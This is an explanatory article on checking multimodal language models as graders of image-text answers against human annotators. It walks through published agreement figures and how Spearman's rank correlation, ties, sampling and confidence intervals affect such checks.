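# Checking multimodal language models as graders of image-text answers against human annotators

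## Why models are used to grade answers that mix text and images

An image-text answer responds to a question with pictures placed between paragraphs of text, as in a repair manual. AI systems can now compose such answers, and their developers need to know which ones are good. Human annotators can score the answers against written criteria, but this is slow and expensive. Developers can instead use a grader, which is a multimodal language model that accepts both text and pictures and scores the answers by the same criteria. Researchers would like to use the grader's scores in place of the annotators', and they usually compare the two on a sample to justify doing so.

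*Multi-modal Retrieval Augmented Multi-modal Generation* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the task abbreviated in its title, M²RAG, with the example of folding a paper airplane. A text-only answer may list every fold correctly and still leave the reader stuck, because "fold the corners in" can describe several different folds. An M²RAG system retrieves web pages about the question, selects the useful paragraphs and images, and writes an answer that places each image at the step it illustrates. The system does not generate any images itself.

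Pictures serve different purposes in different answers. *MRAMG-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives three cases. A photograph can be the whole answer, as when someone asks what a cat looks like. It can share the explanation with the text, as in a step-by-step recipe. It can also enrich a text that would work without it, such as a description of a tourist spot. A picture that suits one purpose may fail at another. For example, a photo of a finished paper airplane shows what one looks like but is nearly useless to someone trying to make the third fold.

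### No answer key

When a question has one right answer, a program can compare the reply with a key, but this rarely works for answers that mix text and images. Good instructions for folding a paper airplane might use one drawing per fold, a single diagram of all the folds, or photographs of only the hard ones, and two good versions might not share a sentence. Ma and colleagues write that their task lacks a "standard optimal answer". In *Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) similarly consider it unrealistic to compare an illustrated story about Snow White with a reference version.

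Yu and colleagues disagree, at least in part. They consider ratings of things like image-text consistency too subjective, whether models or people provide them, and they built a benchmark with an answer key. It has 4,800 questions, each with an image-text answer that human annotators wrote or checked. A key is possible because the answers draw on a fixed collection of documents, so a program can check an answer's pictures against those in the key. However, an equally useful picture missing from the key would presumably count as a mistake. Even with a key, Yu and colleagues keep some model-based scores alongside the statistical ones.

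Older automatic scores also depend too much on wording. Word-overlap measures count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes two well-known faults of these measures. They lower the score of a good caption that uses new words, and they give high scores to almost any caption that uses familiar ones. For example, the instruction "bring both top corners to the middle line" would score badly against the reference "fold the tips to the centre crease". Word overlap also gives no information about the pictures.

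CLIPScore, the measure that Hessel and colleagues proposed instead, needs no reference. It uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that its developers trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together in direction and those for mismatched pairs further apart. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5 because the raw cosines mostly fall between 0 and 0.4. On plain captions of photographs, CLIPScore followed human ratings more closely than the reference-based measures did. It did worse on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture.

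Usefulness also depends on the context in which an image appears. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) studied the descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*. One image shows a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A careful description of the gazebo is useful to someone reading the Wikipedia article on gazebos, but the same description of the same image doesn't help someone reading the article on sculpture. A metric that uses only the image and the description must give both cases the same score.

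Kreiss and colleagues asked 16 blind and low-vision participants to rate 68 image descriptions inside Wikipedia articles. The relevance of the details to the article predicted the overall rating about as strongly as how well participants could imagine the picture. CLIPScore easily separated true descriptions from randomly shuffled ones (an average of 0.73 against 0.43), but it had no significant correlation with any of the human ratings. Adding the article to the formula raised the correlation with the blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings from 0.075 to 0.201, which is still weak.

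They studied descriptions of images rather than images inside answers, but the same problem applies. The photo of the finished airplane matches a text about paper airplanes, so CLIP similarity would probably give it a high score at every step, including those where it doesn't help. The measure works well for filtering out pictures unrelated to the subject. Ma and colleagues use it for roughly that purpose, to discard icons and banners from web pages before any answer is written.

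Liu and colleagues collected human ratings of helpfulness for answers that mix text and images, then compared them with automatic scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how similarly two raters order the same material. The similarity between an answer's text and its images had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the text with a reference text and ignores the images, reached 0.37, so a fair part of what people call helpful apparently lies in the writing. A grader built on GPT-4o, a multimodal model OpenAI released in 2024, reached 0.57.

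### How a model becomes a grader

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A multimodal language model also has a component that converts images into numerical vectors, which the network processes together with the vectors for the words. For grading, its advantage over CLIP is that it accepts instructions. Researchers can define a helpful picture in writing, supply the surrounding paragraphs, and change the criterion by editing the instructions, without retraining the model.

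The prompts of Ma and colleagues are typical. Each contains one image, the text above and below it, a criterion (coherence with the text, helpfulness to the reader, or whether the text refers to the image), and a scale from 0 to 10, divided into bands with worked examples for each. Under helpfulness, a picture of euro notes beside a passage on exchange rates belongs in the lowest band because it shares the text's theme but explains none of it, while a map of the trade routes described in a passage earns a 10. The model must return exactly two lines, a brief reason and then a whole number. The prompt omits the user's original question, so the helpfulness score measures how much the image helps with the neighbouring text, not how much it helps answer the question.

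Studies differ in what they count as an item, the unit that receives one score. For its image criteria, M²RAG scores each image with its surrounding text. Liu and colleagues give their grader the whole answer and the instruction that produced it, and ask for a score from 0 to 5 and an explanation, one criterion at a time. An answer with five images is therefore one item in their study but five under M²RAG's image criteria.

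Models are appealing as graders largely because they cost less than human annotators. With GPT-4o, Ma and colleagues paid $4.76 per 1,000 images for coherence, $4.92 for helpfulness and $4.70 for reference, or about half a cent per score. Their annotators earned about $4.76 an hour, so an hour's wage would buy roughly a thousand model scores on one criterion. If an annotator needs thirty seconds per image, having one person score a thousand images on one criterion takes more than eight hours and costs about $40. At $85 an hour, the rate Meta researchers paid professional annotators for a later benchmark, the same work costs about $700.

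The low price per item also makes it practical to use models for grading that nobody would hire people to do. Ma and colleagues applied their image criteria to about 3,000 generated answers and kept the best 1,600 as training data for smaller models. They still describe the cost of large-scale evaluation as huge, because they scored each answer on eight measures and compared a dozen models, several in more than one set-up. They ran the main comparison on 200 of the 1,000 questions.

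### Annotators and agreement

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge (2024)* describes the usual way of checking a grader, which is to treat the model as a virtual annotator and measure how far it agrees with human annotators. Several people score the same items independently, using the same criteria as the model. If the task is to choose the better of two answers, researchers can measure agreement as the share of pairs on which two raters pick the same answer. When raters give scores from 0 to 10, one person's 7 may be another's 8, so researchers more often check whether two raters put the items in a similar order than whether their scores match exactly.

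Human annotators also disagree with each other, so a grader's rate of agreement with them means little on its own. A grader that makes the same choice as a person on 79% of pairs is doing poorly if two people agree on 95% of them, but about as well as another person if they agree on 80%. Studies therefore report how often annotators agree with each other on the same items, called human-human agreement, alongside how often the grader agrees with the annotators. In M²RAG, three annotators scored 200 samples for each image criterion, and the two kinds of agreement were about equal.

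The human annotators in these studies are quite different groups of people, so a grader that matches one group may not match another. In one of the first multimodal tests, the annotators were six of the paper's own authors. In the study by Kreiss and colleagues, they included blind people, the intended readers of image descriptions. Their ratings differed in some respects from those of sighted participants, who did not share their tendency to prefer longer descriptions.

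### From text judges to multimodal judges

Models were first used to grade text-only answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (2023)* compared GPT-4 with people at choosing the better of two chatbot replies. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between humans. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened.

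*Rating Roulette (2025)* later examined data from the same benchmark and got results less favorable to GPT-4. Raw agreement between humans was 0.827, close to the original figure, but it fell to 0.478 after correcting for chance (two people who toss coins to choose between two replies agree half the time). GPT-4 scored below the humans on both measures, at 0.671 and 0.396. The reversal presumably comes from details such as how ties were treated, and it is a reason for some caution about small leads in either direction.

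Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the idea to models that process images. They assembled 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, including charts, mathematics and photographs, and had six models write about 17,000 text-only responses. Model graders then scored single responses from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, and ranked whole batches. The best grader, OpenAI's GPT-4V, had a correlation of 0.490 with human scores. On pairs, it matched the human choice in 63.6% of cases with ties allowed and 77.3% without. Its batch rankings were further from the human ones. Google's Gemini did worse at scoring, in part because it gave nearly every response about a 4.

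Chen and colleagues concluded that models were good at comparing pairs of answers and poor at scoring them. That may well be right, but the correlation of 0.490 for scores and the match rate of 77.3% for pairs are on different scales, and guessing would get half of the pairs without ties right. Both figures are also out of date. In early 2025, the best graders in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reached 72% when choosing between two responses to image questions. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), covers answers that mix text and images. On these, GPT-4o reached 61.5%, GPT-5 74.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.1%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 74 to 80% across the benchmark's four tasks. Hu and colleagues consider GPT-4o, the grader in M²RAG, no longer suitable for evaluating the best multimodal models.

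Hu and colleagues' figure for humans is above 90%, which makes the graders look far behind. Some of that gap comes from how the pairs were chosen. Hu and colleagues first removed pairs that were easy for graders, on which nine models almost unanimously agreed. They then removed pairs that were hard for people, on which the human annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference.

Checks from 2026 without such a selection tend to show smaller gaps. For written feedback on videos, *FVScore (2026)* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority of annotators in 79.0% of comparisons, while a single annotator matched the majority of the others in 80.0%. For edits of video and sound, *AVENUE (2026)* reports 67.0% agreement between its grader and humans, and 71.1% between humans. For data visualisations, *DV-World (2026)* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.821 for its grader and 0.903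 between humans. But *EnterpriseClawBench (2026)*, which tests AI agents on office work, suggests that agreement on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked text work much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.790, but the correlation on visual work was −0.259. Both figures are rough because they rest on 24 items each, but a check on text work alone would have missed the problem.

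Most of these studies check a model grader against annotators on a sample, then use it to score thousands of items that no annotator looks at. *FVScore* adopts Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main grader because of the 79.0% figure, *AVENUE* calls its own grader reliable at four points below the human figure, and Ma and colleagues call their criteria good proxies for human annotators because the correlations are about equal. This leaves open what researchers would have to show, beyond agreement on a sample, before using those scores in place of human ratings.

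## How Spearman's rank correlation is computed on a sample of ratings

Ma and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between two annotators or between an annotator and the grader. The calculation replaces each rater's scores with ranks, then measures how closely the two sets of ranks rise and fall together. It can be done by hand on a small sample.

### A worked example with eight images

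Suppose an annotator and a grader each score eight images for helpfulness from 0 to 10. For each rater, the image with the lowest score gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 8. Images with the same score each get the average of the ranks they occupy. For example, the annotator gives images F and G a 2, which puts them second and third from the bottom, so both get rank 2.5.

| Image | Annotator's score | Grader's score | Annotator's rank | Grader's rank | Product of distances from 4.5 |
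|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| G | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12.25 |

The average rank is 4.5 for both raters. The last column shows the annotator's rank minus 4.5, multiplied by the grader's rank minus 4.5. This product is positive when both raters rank an image on the same side of the average and negative when they rank it on opposite sides. The products add up to 35.25.

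That sum depends on the number of images, so the next step is to rescale it. The squared distances from 4.5 add up to 41 for the annotator and 41 for the grader. Dividing 35.25 by the square root of 41 × 41 gives ρ = 35.25/41 = 0.86. The result is Pearson's correlation coefficient, the most common measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, computed on ranks instead of scores.

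Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an image's two ranks and n is the number of images. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. Here Σd² is 11.5, and the shortcut gives 0.863 instead of 0.860. Without ties, each rater's squared distances from the mean rank would add up to 42, and each tied pair in this example lowers that sum by 0.5.

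The error is trivial here but can become large. If the grader gave all eight images the same score, every image would have rank 4.5 and the shortcut would give 0.51, which looks like respectable agreement. The full formula would divide by zero, so ρ is undefined. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the shortcut as its definition, although many of the scores it studies are tied. Statistical software normally uses the full formula, so the paper's results may well be unaffected.

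### Offsets and other agreement statistics

The grader's scores average 5.9 and the annotator's 4.5, but this difference does not affect ρ. Adding two points to every grader score would raise the grader's average to 7.9 and its score for image H to 5, compared with the annotator's 0, but ρ would not change because the ranks would stay the same.

Whether this matters depends on how researchers use the scores. Someone choosing the best of several images needs only their order, and an offset that is equal for all systems also leaves the order of the systems unchanged. But if researchers keep only images that score at least 7, the shift changes how many they keep. They keep three of the eight with either the annotator's scores or the grader's original scores, and six after the two-point shift.

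Other agreement statistics differ on this point. The table applies five of them to the eight images, before and after the shift.

| Statistic | Original scores | Grader's scores raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pearson's r | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.64 | 0.21 |

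Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, so the spacing between them matters as well as their order. It is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that adding one very distant point to a noisy set of scores can raise r to 0.99, while Kendall's τ stays at 0.82.

Kendall's τ compares the items two at a time. The eight images form 28 pairs. Both raters order 22 of these the same way and two in opposite ways, and one rater ties the images in each of the other four. The τ-b version divides 22 − 2 by 26, the number of pairs after adjusting for ties, which gives 0.77. τ is lower than ρ here, as it usually is for the same data, so a τ of 0.77 in one study doesn't mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.86 in another.

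Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha compare the distance between the two scores an image received with the distance expected by chance, so both fall when one rater is consistently more generous. Alpha falls further because it estimates chance from the two raters' pooled scores, whereas kappa keeps each rater's scores separate, so the offset also increases the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, therefore treats correlations as signs of association and not as reliability in the strict sense. It also covers the intraclass correlation, only some versions of which penalise offsets.

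These statistics are hard to compare across studies. *MuRAR* (2024), which tested a system that adds images to text answers, reports an alpha of 0.42 among eight annotators and a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 between the top two. The figures may differ partly because they are different statistics, but picking the best pair of annotators would raise almost any measure of agreement.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) object to using alpha for graders at all, because it assumes interchangeable raters and they don't think a person and a model are interchangeable. Reporting ρ with each rater's average score is a simple way to show both how similarly the raters rank the answers and how far apart their scores are on average.

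### Ties on a scale from 0 to 10

A sample of 200 images contains 19,900 pairs. A rater who used all 11 values on a scale from 0 to 10 equally often would give both images the same score in about 9% of those pairs, and real raters produce more ties because they use some values more than others. Across 30 sets of ratings of generated text, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave both items the same score in an average of 27% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 10, and 43% on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 100 the figure was still 21%, perhaps because the model gives round numbers more often. Averaging ten scores per item reduced ties on the ten-point scale from 27% to 5%.

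Coarse scales can lower ρ even when the underlying judgments are the same. A simulation in *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* used two continuous variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.48. Sorting each variable into five categories, with one variable spread very unevenly across its categories, lowered ρ to 0.42.

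Researchers disagree about what a tie means. Deutsch and colleagues studied machine translation, where professional translators mark errors and the score depends on how many errors there are and how severe they are. In their English-German data, 53% of translation pairs had tied human scores, and in most of these both translations were error-free. They consider such ties real information and want automatic metrics to get credit for reproducing them.

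They give a small example that applies equally well to images. Suppose an annotator scores six images 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, reversing only the top two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, imposing an order on the four images the annotator tied at 0. Kendall's τ-b is almost the same for both graders, at 0.78 and 0.77. Spearman's ρ separates them somewhat better, at 0.92 and 0.85.

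Deutsch and colleagues instead propose pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or ties. The two graders score 0.93 and 0.60 on this measure. Some metrics produce scores with many decimal places and almost never tie, so Deutsch and colleagues count differences below a threshold as ties. They search the data for the threshold that gives the metric its best result.

How ties are treated can change which metric looks best. Among 18 metrics for English-German translation, one that prompts GPT-4 for a score came first under τ-b, sixth under pairwise accuracy, and fifteenth under an older version of τ that counts every tie in the metric's scores as an error.

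Gao and colleagues doubt that the argument extends to coarser ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, two items may both get a 4 because the rater could not record a slight preference, so a metric that separates them might be right. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), one of whom also worked on the original proposal, raise another objection in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. Pairwise accuracy treats a reversal between two nearly equal translations as seriously as one between a good translation and a terrible one.

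An alternative measure computes Pearson's r on the score differences between translations of the same sentence. One English-German test included two further rounds of human annotation, treated as if they were metrics. They ranked first and second under this measure, but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure.

When two images in answers get the same rating, they are probably equally good at some points on the scale but not at others. Two images that score 0 because they are unrelated to the text are likely to be equally useless, but two that score 7 may well differ in ways the annotator would notice if asked to choose between them. Spearman's ρ with shared ranks is a reasonable compromise, but the share of tied pairs for each rater is worth reporting too.

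### How the choice of items changes ρ

The same grader can get very different values of ρ on different samples, even when no individual score changes. In the example, ρ is 0.86 on all eight images, but only 0.50 on the four that the annotator scored highest and 0.63 on the other four. The full set includes easy comparisons, such as image A against image H, which are lost when the sample covers only half the range. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

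*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tests language models as judges of entity alignment, which means deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing, such as a film or a disease. The two researchers scored 102 pairs of records themselves and compared their average scores with those of three language models. Across all pairs, ρ was between 0.86 and 0.92. It was between 0.78 and 0.87 on the 52 pairs that did not match, but only between 0.23 and 0.41 on the 50 that did.

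The human scores for the matching pairs were all high, averaging 9.8 out of 10, so there was little ranking for the models to reproduce. The models could also see an alignment system's decision about each pair, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal had suspected that these decisions influenced them. They conclude that the low correlations are consistent with this influence but don't establish it, because the small spread in human scores would lower ρ anyway.

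A ρ of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning. Researchers could raise it by adding obviously irrelevant images to the sample, without improving the grader. In M²RAG, the early filtering of irrelevant images probably lowers ρ, because it leaves fewer easy comparisons. A sample should resemble the material that the grader will score in practice, and a histogram of the annotators' scores lets readers see how much those scores varied.

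### Pooling items from several systems

A sample often contains answers from several systems. Researchers can compute one ρ over all the items, or compute ρ for each system and average the values. They can also compute ρ for each question, comparing only the systems' answers to that question. These approaches can give quite different results.

Suppose an annotator rates four images from a weak system 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four from a strong system 6, 7, 8 and 9. A grader rates the same images, in the same order, 2, 4, 1 and 3 for the weak system and 7, 9, 6 and 8 for the strong one. Within each system ρ is zero, so the grader does not help tell a system's better images from its worse ones. Pooled over all eight images, ρ is 0.76, entirely because the grader scores the strong system higher.

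Pooling ratings across systems can also hide agreement within each system. Suppose the annotator gives one system's images 1, 3, 5 and 7 and another's 2, 4, 6 and 8, while the grader gives the first system's images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the second's 5, 6, 7 and 8. The grader ranks each system's images in the same order as the annotator, but the pooled ρ is 0.67 because the grader favours the second system far more than the annotator does.

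Pooling systems could both raise and lower correlations in the same data, but it seems to raise them more often. In Gao and colleagues' data, the average correlation between GPT-4o's scores on the ten-point scale and human scores was 0.35 within a single system's output and 0.53 with all the systems pooled.

Differences between questions can have the same effect as differences between systems. Dilanni and Deutsch report results for a deliberately useless translation metric whose only input is the source sentence. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so its correlation within sentences is zero. Across all sentences, however, its Pearson correlation with human scores is 0.26, thirteenth of 26 metrics, presumably because it has learned which sentences are hard to translate. A grader of images could similarly raise its correlation by scoring pictures higher for folding instructions,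 where they tend to help more, than for questions about tax law, even if it could not tell a good folding diagram from a bad one.

Calculating ρ separately for each group also has a drawback, because ρ is undefined when one rater gives every item in a group the same score. In practice, researchers leave such groups out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate a metric's average correlation. They rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, which produced ties in the groups that were hardest to score. Those groups dropped out, and the average for the rest rose considerably. The same problem could easily arise with answers that contain two or three images, so a study that averages over answers should report how many it left out.

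### How precise the result is

A different random sample of 200 images would give a somewhat different ρ. To estimate this variation, the usual method first applies Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which makes the random error roughly symmetrical. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved standard error for Spearman's ρ, which on the z scale is √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and the reverse transformation converts its ends back into correlations. According to *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, intervals of this form have fairly accurate coverage.

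With ρ = 0.5 and n = 200, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.076. The interval on the z scale runs from 0.401 to 0.697, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.38 and 0.60.

| Number of items | Approximate 95% interval for ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| 200 | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. For the eight images in the example, the formula gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.98, though the formula is hardly reliable for so small a sample. The two correlations from *EnterpriseClawBench*, each based on 24 items, also have wide intervals: about 0.52 to 0.92 for text work (correlation 0.790) and about −0.60 to 0.17 for visual work (correlation −0.259). These intervals do not overlap, so the grader very probably did worse on visual work, but how much worse is unclear.

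The bootstrap is an alternative that relies less on a formula. Researchers draw 200 items at random, with replacement, from their sample of 200, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps both its grader score and its annotator score. They rank the new set, compute ρ, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the ρ values is the interval. *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, a study of card-game players, used the bootstrap for its values of ρ because Fisher's method was designed for Pearson's r and might introduce error. The same draws can give an interval for the difference between two correlations, such as grader-human and human-human agreement on the same items. This is better than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because an unusual draw of items tends to move both correlations together.

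Neither method covers every source of variation. Ma and colleagues ran their grader three times and reported how much the correlations varied between runs, which reflects the grader's randomness but not the choice of images. Resampling images does not show how the correlations would change with different annotators.

The formula and the simple bootstrap also assume that the items are independent, which is doubtful when several images come from the same answer. Those images share a subject, a writing style and the system that chose them, and they may share a mistake by the grader, such as misreading the text around them. The solution is for the bootstrap to draw whole answers instead of single images, including all of an answer's images each time that answer is drawn.

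Taking several images from the same answer can make the interval much wider. Suppose 200 images come from 40 answers with five images each. If each rater gave the same score to all five images in an answer, the sample would contain no more information than 40 separate images, and the interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from about 0.20 to 0.71 instead of from 0.38 to 0.60. Most real samples should fall between these two cases.

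## What the published checks did and found

In M²RAG, GPT-4o scored each image for coherence with the surrounding text, helpfulness in understanding that text, and reference (whether the text mentions or explains the image). Ma and colleagues compared these scores with those of three annotators.

### The three criteria in M²RAG

On every criterion, the image only has to suit the text above or below it, not both. The prompts give three short examples for each band of the scale, and the table shows some of them.

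| Score | Coherence | Helpfulness | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A pizza beside a history of ancient Greece | A person at a blank screen beside a text on how the internet influenced literature | 0: a mountain view beside a text on office workflows. 1–3: a futuristic games console beside a passing mention of new gaming technology |
| 4–6 | Harvard graduates beside a text on the cost of a degree | A car with a vented hood beside a text on such hoods that covers details the picture doesn't show | A skier whom the text mentions, though its real subject is ski races |
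| 7–9 | A chart of smartphone sales beside a text on market trends | A table of web browsers beside a text on why people dislike Internet Explorer | A city map that the text mentions correctly but a little awkwardly |
| 10 | A diagram of the heart beside an explanation of how blood circulates | A diagram of the digestive system beside an explanation of digestion | A diagram of the circulatory system beside an explanation of blood flow |

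One image can get different scores on the three criteria. Suppose an answer about paper airplanes puts a photo of the finished plane next to the third fold, with the sentence "The photo below shows the finished plane." Coherence would probably be 4 to 6, because the photo matches the subject of the text but not the step. Helpfulness would be 3 or less, because the photo doesn't show how to make the fold. Reference would be 7 or more, because the text introduces the photo correctly. A clear diagram of the third fold that the text never mentions would get top marks for coherence and helpfulness but at most 3 for reference.

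The criteria are less distinct than this in the prompts' examples. A close-up of a public toilet seat, paired with a text on how such seats differ from those at home, gets a 10 for both coherence and helpfulness. A close-up of a laptop keyboard gets 7 to 9 on both. In several of the coherence examples, the reason given for the score is how much the image helps the reader. The circulatory diagram gets full marks for reference, although nothing in the example indicates that the text mentions the diagram.

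GPT-4o's scores for groups of systems suggest that coherence and helpfulness also overlap in practice. Ma and colleagues report averages for four groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Coherence ranges from 54 to 72, and helpfulness is always 8 to 9 points lower. A good result on one therefore makes a good result on the other much less surprising, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

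The coherence prompt also gives no criteria for choosing between scores in the same band, such as 1 and 3 or 7 and 9. These choices affect Spearman's ρ, which depends on the order of all the scores, but they can't alone explain why the annotators' correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. If two raters always chose the same band and picked a score within it at random, ρ would be about 0.96 with images spread evenly over the four bands, and about 0.8 with 60% of the images in a single band. The annotators must therefore often have put the same image in different bands.

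### The M²RAG results

Ma and colleagues selected 200 samples at random. The three annotators scored them independently, using the same criteria as GPT-4o, which scored them three times. The table gives the average ρ for the three pairs of annotators and for the three pairs of GPT-4o with an annotator. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for the average ρ between GPT-4o and the annotators, treating it as a single correlation on 200 independent images.

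| Criterion | Grader-human ρ | Human-human ρ | Interval for the grader's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| Helpfulness | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Reference | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.68 |

For helpfulness, Ma and colleagues give 0.57 in their text and 0.56 in their table, a difference too small to matter. The ± figures beside the grader's correlations cover only variation between the three runs, not variation from the choice of images.

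GPT-4o's average is slightly higher than the human average for coherence and helpfulness, but the differences are too small to show that it is a better rater. The margin of error for the difference between the two averages is narrower than the intervals in the table. It would be roughly 0.07 in either direction if scores were normally distributed and all true correlations were equal. GPT-4o's lead of 0.03 on helpfulness is therefore compatible with anything from a deficit of 0.04 to a lead of 0.10. A margin of this size also makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was far behind the annotators on average. A proper test would need the individual scores.

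Ma and colleagues also report the highest and lowest correlations. On all three criteria, the lowest correlation between GPT-4o and an annotator is below the lowest between two annotators. Since the average correlations are about equal, GPT-4o must have agreed with some annotators rather better than with others. With only three annotators, it's hard to know whether the one it agreed with least was an unusual rater or held a common view that GPT-4o misses.

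### Are the M²RAG scores a good proxy?

Ma and colleagues conclude that their metrics are a good proxy for human annotators. The design partly supports this, since they chose the samples at random, the annotators didn't see each other's scores, and GPT-4o had the same instructions as the people. For these three criteria and these 200 samples, replacing one annotator with GPT-4o would apparently have changed the average agreement very little. What this implies about the quality of the scores is harder to judge, because it depends on why the annotators disagreed.

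However, the conclusion covers more than the check did. M²RAG's overall score is the plain average of eight measures, and the comparison with annotators leaves out five of them: the four text measures (fluency, relevance, context precision and faithfulness) and image recall, which falls when an answer omits useful images. Context precision and faithfulness use a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4o's results wouldn't apply to them in any case.

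It is also unclear which systems produced the 200 samples, and this could affect the correlations substantially. Some of the systems write the text and choose the images in one step. Others write the text, insert images, and then revise each passage to suit its image. When text-only language models do the writing, the average reference score is 29.6 out of 100 for the single-step method and 78.1 for the multi-step one. Coherence scores differ much less, at 62.5 and 72.2.

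If the sample mixed the two methods, many comparisons on reference would be easy, because they would be between images that the text discusses and images that it ignores. That would raise both the human-human and the grader-human correlation. This may partly explain why both are highest for reference, though reference is also the most factual of the three criteria. A correlation of 0.59 would be more impressive if all the samples came from multi-step systems.

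In their discussion of limitations, Ma and colleagues consider ranking pairs of answers a better way to assess overall performance than scoring from 0 to 10, but their check did not include such comparisons. The check is best read as good evidence that GPT-4o in 2024 could apply three written criteria to single images about as consistently as one more annotator, but very little evidence about the overall score.

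### VIEScore and generated images

*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had already used the correlation between human raters as a yardstick for images that AI systems generate or edit. A 2024 revision added GPT-4o. The human ratings came from ImagenHub, a benchmark in which three people rate each image 0, 0.5 or 1 on two aspects. Semantic consistency is how well the image follows the prompt and any other input, such as a photo of a particular dog that should appear in it. Perceptual quality is whether the image looks natural and free of distortions. The study used 14,403 ratings of images from 29 systems.

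The grader had more detailed instructions than the human annotators. It answered several questions about each image on a scale from 0 to 10, and the lowest answer within each of two aspects, consistency and quality, became the score for that aspect. For example, if a picture should combine a given dog and a given hat, the grader rates how well the image follows the prompt and how closely the dog and the hat each match the ones given. If those ratings are 9, 9 and 2, the picture gets a 2 for consistency. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two aspect scores, so it is zero if either of them is zero.

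Across seven tasks, GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with human ratings at an average ρ of 0.40, compared with 0.45 between humans. Ku and colleagues report that their method matches human raters in grading image generation but struggles in grading image editing. GPT-4o's results on individual tasks show a different pattern.

| Task | Images the grader must compare | Grader-human ρ | Human-human ρ |
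|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an image from a text prompt | 1 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Generating an image of a given subject | 2 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Generating an image from a guide, such as an outline | 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Editing a marked area of an image | 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Editing an image by text instruction | 2 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Putting a given subject into an existing image | 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Combining two given subjects in a new image | 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

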